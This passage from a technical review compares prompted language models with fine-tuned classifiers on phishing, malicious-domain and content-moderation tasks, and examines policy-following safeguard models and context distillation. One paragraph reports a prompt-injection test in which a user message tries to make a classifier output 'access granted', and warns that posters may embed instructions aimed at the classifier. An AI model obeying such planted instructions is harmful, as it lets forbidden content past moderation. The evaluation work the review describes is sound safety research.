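Another early comparison favoured training. In 2024, *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning?* tested both methods on 1,000 web addresses, some of which led to phishing pages. The best prompted model, Claude 2, reached an F1 of 92.74% when given a cybersecurity role and asked for brief reasons. GPT-2-medium, which has only 345 million parameters, reached 97.29% after fine-tuning. However, the prompted models had a disadvantage because each prompt asked about 50 addresses.

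Later prompted models did well on similar tasks, so training doesn't always outperform prompting by a useful margin. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), Grok 3 was 94.05% accurate with six examples in the prompt. In *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection*, Trikilis and Rashid (2026) found that a prompt with a structured reasoning method performed about as well as a supervised model and needed much less training data.

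A related problem is recognising domain names generated by an algorithm. Some malware produces thousands of these names and tries them until it finds one that its operator has registered. Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán (2025), in *The machines are watching*, asked nine commercial models to recognise such names, and their accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 89.3%. Adding guidance on which features of the name to analyse, much as Welch's prompt does, barely improved accuracy.

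The models also leaned towards calling domains malicious. On real traffic from a university's servers, which contained only harmless domains, most models did 11% to 24% worse than before. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues blame the models rather than the prompts, but each request contained up to 125 domains, which may have made it hard for the models to apply the guidance to each name.

*LLMs for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection* (Leyva La O, Catania and Parlanti, 2024) compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, using Llama 3 8B for both. Fine-tuning on domain-specific data improved detection, while the prompted model could adapt to new threats with little retraining.

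### Small trained models and prompted frontier models

General text classification shows a similar pattern. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) found what its title states, and two comparisons from 2026 found the same with newer commercial models.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on classifying 2,000 events from a terrorism database. ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned model with 110 million parameters, was 79.7% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Gemini Flash, the best commercial model prompted without examples. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested models on identifying how two things named in a text are related. Across seven datasets, a fine-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.821, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the three had examples in the prompt.

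These results don't show how a trained model compares with a frontier model that has a full codebook. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the prompt listed the permitted relations, and *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* acknowledges that examples or written-out reasoning would probably have helped the commercial models. On Çelebi and Penczynski's strategic tasks, a full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by more than any of the gaps above. A developer who has a detailed codebook should therefore expect a smaller gain from training than these comparisons suggest.

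How a fine-tuned model compares also depends on the choice of frontier model. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested models on sorting Reddit posts into four mental health categories. On the anxiety category, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an F1 of 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5's 0.846. Luna's answer was not a valid label for 15.1% of the posts, while Sonnet's was always valid. Huynh and Pham count invalid answers as errors but recommend reporting them separately, since a developer can often fix a format problem without training the model.

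### The number of labels needed to break even

Collecting more labels doesn't change a prompted model's score, but it usually raises a trained model's score until that score levels off. The break-even point is the number of labels at which the trained model overtakes the prompted one.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, estimated how many labelled examples BERT and RoBERTa need to outperform prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets. They repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times because the result depends on which training examples are used and on other random choices. In their cautious estimate, the trained model outperforms the prompted model only when its mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation.

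| Task | Number of categories | Break-even, on average | Break-even, cautious | Break-even against prompts with examples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| News topics | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
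| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The paper's main figure is an average of 100 labels, but the range is more useful for planning. The plain mean of the third column is 680, mainly because the yes-or-no questions need so many labels.

Iqbal and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with stronger models on both sides. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, and a QLoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the range in which each trained model's macro-F1 clearly overtook Jev's, meaning the 95% interval for the difference was above zero.

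| Task | Number of categories | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels needed, DeBERTa | Labels needed, Qwen with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (HWU64) | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.978 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

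In the 2024 study, tasks with only two categories needed the most labels, but here the number needed rises with the number of categories, so the number of categories can't be the whole explanation. The prompted model's starting score matters too, since a trained model has much less room to overtake Jev when Jev scores 0.978 than when it scores 0.514. With more categories, the same number of labels also provides fewer examples of each. With 100 labels, 50 of CLINC150's 150 categories had no training example, and DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev. Qwen scored only 2.6 points below Jev, probably because it could already read the category names.

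The question-type task appears in both tables. Measured by average performance, its break-even point was 30 labels in the earlier study and about 765 for DeBERTa in the later one. The setups differ, so the increase may not be due to progress alone, but it is a good reason not to rely on old break-even figures. Jev isn't a frontier language model, and a stronger prompted model could raise the break-even point further.

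Some of the estimates also favour the trained models. Iqbal and colleagues chose training settings with a large labelled development set that a developer with 100 labels wouldn't have. When they instead held back 20% of each label budget to choose the settings, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but Qwen only matched Jev on CLINC150. For the two user-request tasks, every model also received a shortlist of 18 to 22 options that always included the right one. A real system would have to choose among all the options or produce the shortlist itself.

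Tables of business data may need even fewer labels. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared traditional trained classifiers with small, cheap language models on 18 such datasets. In 86% of cases, the trained classifier needed only the labels already available to outperform the language model. The study recommends using a prompted model as a stopgap while collecting the first labels.

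### Learning the wrong cue

A trained classifier can score well by relying on a cue that nobody intended it to use. In Huynh and Pham's data, each post was labelled with the forum it came from, and 69.3% of posts from the anxiety forum contained a word such as "anxiety" or "anxious". To measure how much the models relied on such words, Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the posts and ran the test again.

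| Model | F1 on anxiety, original posts | F1 on anxiety, names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned with QLoRA | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 0.806 | 0.720 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model lost the most and the prompted model the least. Without the names, Qwen found only 41.8% of the anxiety posts and put many posts under depression, the most common category. Fine-tuning may have taught it to rely on the names, but BERT was also trained on this data and lost only half as much. Huynh and Pham didn't test Qwen without fine-tuning, which would have shown how much of the loss came from training.

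A look-alike detector could learn a similar shortcut. If nearly every hyphenated name in its training data is fake, the hyphen alone will predict the label well, and the model may flag the genuine duke-energy.com because of its hyphen. A developer can check for this by removing hyphens from fake names in the test set or adding genuine hyphenated names to it.

Broader training data doesn't always prevent such problems. Bobe and colleagues fine-tuned three models to label emails SPAM or LEGIT, using a mixture of three email collections. On a test set from the same mixture, fine-tuning raised Gemma 2 9B's F1 from 0.50 to 0.91 and a Mistral model's from 0.70 to 0.84, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 0.59 to 0.66. They attribute the smaller gain to Llama's architecture, but they used the same training settings for all three models, and other settings might have suited Llama better.

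### Training for robustness to wording

Fine-tuning can also aim to make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared ways of doing this on four small models. They trained the models on 48 datasets, most of which came with several differently worded prompts, and tested them on 11 datasets of tasks that weren't in the training data.

The methods differed mainly in how they filled a batch, the group of examples a program processes before updating the weights. The table shows the two smallest models' Rouge-L scores on the worst wording. Rouge-L compares the model's text with the expected answer, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

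| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 0.210 | 0.308 |
| All wordings, shuffled | 0.310 | 0.406 |
| All wordings of an example in the same batch | 0.379 | 0.452 |
| Only one wording in each batch | 0.363 | 0.449 |

Training on several wordings clearly helped these models. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using only one wording in each batch because it gave the most consistent gains across average, best and worst scores. Mixing all the wordings in the same batch did slightly better on the worst wording but reduced the scores on the best one. They found that different wordings of the same example would have moved 57% to 64% of the weights in opposite directions, which is a likely cause.

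Two other, more complicated methods mostly did no better. One penalises differences between a model's output probabilities under two wordings of the same prompt, and the other trains the model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Both often achieved their immediate aim in training, but the effect largely disappeared on new tasks.

Under every method, the gap between the best and worst wording remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance. Several methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on its worst wording to between 0.458 and 0.473, compared with 0.519 after training on one wording. The models have at most 8 billion parameters and started without instruction tuning, so the results may not apply to current commercial models, which have already had a great deal of instruction tuning.

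A developer who trains a classifier for one fixed prompt may not need it to be robust to rewording. Such robustness also doesn't show that a model follows the rules, since a model that ignores them is unaffected by rewording. Training a model to follow rules also requires pairs of prompts whose rules imply different answers.

### The cost of labels and of changing the rules

Labelling 500 examples at 30 seconds each takes one person about four hours, and labelling 5,000 takes about 42. Having two people label every example independently doubles the time, and discussing their disagreements adds more. A developer who uses a prompted classifier instead still needs some labels to test it.

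A stronger model can produce labels much more cheaply than human annotators, as ChatGPT did for Welch. Such labels can teach a smaller model the format and the obvious patterns, but not a convention that only the annotators share, because the stronger model hasn't learned it either.

A small model is cheap to run once trained, and the developer can keep the data in-house. But *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning?* points out that the developer has to retrain it as phishing tactics change, whereas a commercial provider maintains a prompted model, though the provider's updates can make an existing prompt work less well.

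A change in how common each category is may matter less than a change in attackers' tactics. Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test data 2,000 times to simulate changes in category frequency. On average, the accuracy of Jev's confidence scores fell by at most one percentage point more than that of the fine-tuned DeBERTa's scores. Individual changes could still reduce accuracy much more, and the simulation didn't alter the texts within each category, as attackers would.

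Prompting's clearest advantage over fine-tuning is that rules are easier to change. To allow hyphenated versions of a company's name, the developer of a prompted detector edits one sentence and checks the affected domains. With a fine-tuned detector, the old training labels still mark those domains as fake, so the developer has to find and relabel them, retrain the model, and repeat the tests. Editing the fine-tuned model's prompt may not be enough, since Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuned models kept even more firmly to the original labels when a prompt renamed the categories.

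Adding an exception in code avoids retraining for some policy changes, but a revised definition of hate speech is much harder to code. For policies that change often, another option is a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose training is meant to make it apply whatever policy the prompt contains.

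## Models trained to apply any written policy

A classifier fine-tuned on one task is limited to the rules used to label its training data. Some developers instead train a model on many policies, hoping it will apply whichever one it is later given. A policy is the set of written rules for one classifier, often rules about what content a platform allows.

Each training example has a policy *s*, an item *x* and the label *y* that the item should get under that policy. The loss can be −log *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*), as in single-task training, but *s* varies between examples. If one policy allows insults between players and another bans them, a message that insults another player gets a different label under each. The model can predict both labels correctly only by using the policy.

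### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models built to apply any written policy. The developer puts a policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict. A games forum could use it with a policy on posts about cheating.

According to OpenAI's model card, the larger version has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on one H100 graphics card. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

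OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Reinforcement learning rewarded that model for labels that matched correct judgments by human experts. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of the same approach. OpenAI did not directly optimize the models' written reasoning during training. It warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that this reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

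### What the special training adds

OpenAI compared the models with the gpt-oss models they were tuned from and with the much larger gpt-5-thinking. In the multi-policy test, a model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if it is right under every one. The other two columns give F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages that users sent to a chatbot. All figures are percentages.

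| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

On the two public datasets, the untuned models already scored close to the trained ones. Training added about 2.5 points of F1 for the larger model and 4 for the smaller one.

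The scoring on the multi-policy test magnifies small differences, which makes the gains of 13.8 and 11.5 points look much bigger. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per item, but if there were five and errors were independent, scores of 46.3% and 32.5% would correspond to about 86% and 80% accuracy on each policy.

It's also unclear what the models learned. The multi-policy test was internal, and the training rewarded agreement with expert judgments. If the training and the test used the same experts or similar policies, the models could have learned unwritten conventions as well as a general skill at reading policies. ToxicChat is a better check because its labels come from outside OpenAI, and gpt-5-thinking beat both safeguard models on it without the special training. But OpenAI wrote its own short policy for that test, so a model that followed the policy exactly could still disagree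 with some of the labels.

The training may also have made the models worse at resisting user messages that contradict the system message. In one test, a user message tries to make the model output "access granted" against the system message. The larger model's pass rate fell from 78.0% before the training to 72.8% after it, and the smaller model's from 63.9% to 51.2%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for these models, so the figures may not carry over to classification. They are still a reason for caution, because people who post forbidden content have a motive to include instructions to the classifier.

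OpenAI names two other limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reasoning about every item also takes a lot of time and computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. To limit this, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they pick out. It also sometimes lets the reasoning finish after the user has received a response.

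### Training on contradictory policies

OpenAI has said little about the policies it used in training, but Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe theirs in detail in *CoPE*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to read a policy and a text and output a single token, 0 or 1.

The researchers started with one moderate policy in each of seven areas, such as hate speech and drug sales, and wrote four stricter or looser versions of each. In some areas they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups without changing the other wording. The same texts received different labels under different versions, so a general sense of what is offensive wasn't enough to predict the labels.

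This works only if each policy clearly implies one label. To find unclear wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase a policy. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. The researchers read the texts where the labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Any developer could use this method to find ambiguous rules by reading only the texts where the labels differ.

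On texts and policy versions kept out of training, CoPE's F1 was 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, while GPT-4o's was 87% and 30%. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, both scored 84%. CoPE may therefore lead on the internal tests partly because it was trained on the way its developers wrote and labelled policies. The held-out policies were also variations on ones used in training.

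Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on outside facts or an author's intentions. Detecting look-alike domains requires knowing who owns a domain, so CoPE's results provide little evidence of how well such a model would detect them.

*DynaGuard* (2025) provides evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to apply new rules. Training a small Qwen model on standard safety data raised its average F1 on safety benchmarks from 41.0% to 79.6%. On DynaBench, which tests models on user-written rules that weren't in the training data, its F1 rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%. The DynaGuard models were therefore also trained on examples with user-written rules.

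*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to records of what AI agents did. Some of its training examples change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the same record. Others keep the policy and change the record, for instance so that the agent refuses an action instead of carrying it out. A third set reorders or renames the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. The model has to list every rule the agent broke, and it gets partial credit for an incomplete list during reinforcement learning.

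The table shows how often models correctly judged whether there was any violation, in percent. AdaptiveSafety is the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Jev | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the benchmark that came with its own training data. This is probably partly because AdaptiveSafety consists largely of agent records and DynaBench largely of conversations. But Jev and GPT-5.2 both beat DynaGuard on DynaBench, and neither is known to have trained on either dataset. Special training seems to bring small models close to large general ones on familiar kinds of policy, but to help less or not at all on other kinds.

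### Exceptions and invented frameworks

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of unfamiliar policies. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three policies. The first has about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The second adds exceptions, which can cancel a violation, and conditions, which can create one, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules and a similar structure, but uses invented terms that the policy defines. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right violations.

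| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The longer list explains only part of the safeguard model's drop in score. A score of 38.6% on 16 rules corresponds to about 94% accuracy per rule if errors are independent. At that rate, the model would get all 29 rules right about 18% of the time, but it did so only 2% of the time.

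Judging one rule at a time brought the score back to 42.3%. In these runs, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, so the model no longer had to work out which rules affected one another. It could apparently apply most exceptions when someone pointed them out. A developer with a fixed policy has to do this grouping only once.

When the policy included exceptions, they were the main source of error for most models given the whole policy. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the context showed that it didn't apply.

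Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among models set the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, but exact matching fails a case if even one label differs. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match the full list in only about half of the 33-rule cases. The labelling models included predecessors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which may have helped those two models. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop from 38.6% to 2.0%.

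Other small models trained to read policies did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard. DynaGuard-8B matched the full list in 6.5% of cases with separate rules and almost never at the two harder levels, even when it judged one rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the untuned gpt-oss models, so their results don't show whether the special training helped with unfamiliar policies.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor to its October 2025 models, which *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* still cited in November 2026. Other groups have released newer models of this kind. One is *SingGuard* (2026), which handles images as well as text and has three modes. The fast mode returns a label immediately, the slow mode goes through the rules one by one, and the hybrid mode stops early if the model is confident.

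### Whether the verdict follows the policy

Good accuracy across many policies doesn't prove that a model uses them. Suppose two policies imply different labels for a share *d* of the texts. A model that ignores the policy gives each text the same label both times, so its average accuracy over the two policies can be as high as

1 − *d*/2.

A model that ignores the policy could still be 90% accurate across two policies that disagree on 20% of texts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of image classifiers. It tests the same image under two policies that require different answers and gives credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero.

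In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) directly tested rule adherence on text. For each item that violated the policy, they deleted only the rule or rules it broke, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". In a separate test, they shuffled the rules.

| Model | Changed to "safe" after the deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
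| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the only one of the three trained to apply user-written policies. It had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order, but it responded least to the deletion and lost the most accuracy when the order changed. Li and colleagues conclude that its training eroded an ability that ordinary instruction-tuned models keep. Similarly, when Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned models on one codebook, accuracy rose but adherence to renamed categories mostly did not improve.

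The conclusion about erosion is slightly too strong. DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the Qwen model, so they aren't the same model before and after training. The untuned Qwen model also had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, so it probably labeled many of the violating items safe from the start. If the first column includes those items, Qwen's score is inflated by verdicts that never changed. Even so, a 36% rate is poor for a model meant to follow the supplied rules.

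Reasoning improved adherence much more than accuracy. It raised Qwen's rate on the deletion test by 18 points but its accuracy in the original order by less than 2. A developer who looked only at accuracy might turn reasoning off to save time, since reasoning increased the average response time from about 0.2 to 8.4 seconds.

Li and colleagues tried to get the benefit of reasoning with less computation. Their model, LPG-4B, does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it never turns into words, then gives a verdict and the number of any broken rule. It took about 0.7 seconds per item. But on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it was 72.2% accurate, only slightly better than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

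None of these studies ran the deletion test on gpt-oss-safeguard. SafePyramid comes closest, because it has models judge the same conversations under different policies, but its scores don't show how often a verdict changed when it should have. A developer can check whether verdicts change by adding an invented exception to the policy, like the earlier rule about names containing "garden".

### Policies published as prompts

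Someone still has to write the policies that these models apply. In March 2026, OpenAI published six policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), they cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods.

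OpenAI says it published these policies because even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad safety goal into precise rules. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped decide what the policies should cover and how to handle edge cases. The policies are open source, and OpenAI encourages developers to adapt, extend and translate them. It calls them a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

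The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so developers who adopt one of these policies still have to test it. They also have to retest it if they change the wording, even if the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how many extra verdicts changed when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. Of the models tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A good result with the published English text therefore doesn't guarantee a good result with an adapted or translated version.

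### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation takes the opposite approach by training a model to behave as though it had a particular prompt, then removing the prompt. The usual method, described in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), uses two copies of one model. One copy, the teacher, receives the prompt, and the other, the student, is trained to match the teacher's output without it.

Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the teacher gives to a next token *v* when it has the prompt, and *q*(*v*) the student's probability without it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise

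Σ *q*(*v*) log[*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)],

where the sum covers the possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives True a probability of 0.9 and False 0.1. If the student gives True only 0.6, the loss is 0.31. At 0.85, it falls to 0.01.

The student writes its own answer, and the teacher's probabilities show how to correct it at each token, so the student practises on the kinds of mistakes it makes. In older versions of this method, the student learned from answers the teacher had written.

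One experiment used a system prompt for deciding whether a statement violates safety standards. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 test items from three datasets of tweets and hate speech.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

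The distilled models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. This is odd because a perfect copy of the prompted Llama 3.2 3B would score 69.5%, and the training objective contains no reference labels. Perhaps the small model often gave unusable answers and training made its format more consistent. The choice of checkpoint, or saved version of the model, may also have raised the scores. In the study's mathematics and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two training steps and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. If they did the same here, the distilled scores are somewhat too high.

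The new method also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When the researchers used it to distill the safety prompt into a small Qwen model, accuracy on medical questions stayed close to its original level, about 4 points higher than with the older method.

Distillation lets a classifier handle millions of items without processing a long prompt each time. To change a rule, the developer edits the prompt and distils again, with no relabelling because the prompted teacher supplies the answers. However, any rule that the teacher does not follow will probably have no effect on the student either. The distilled model no longer has a written rule that the developer can delete to see whether the verdict changes, so the developer has to test rule adherence on the teacher before distilling.
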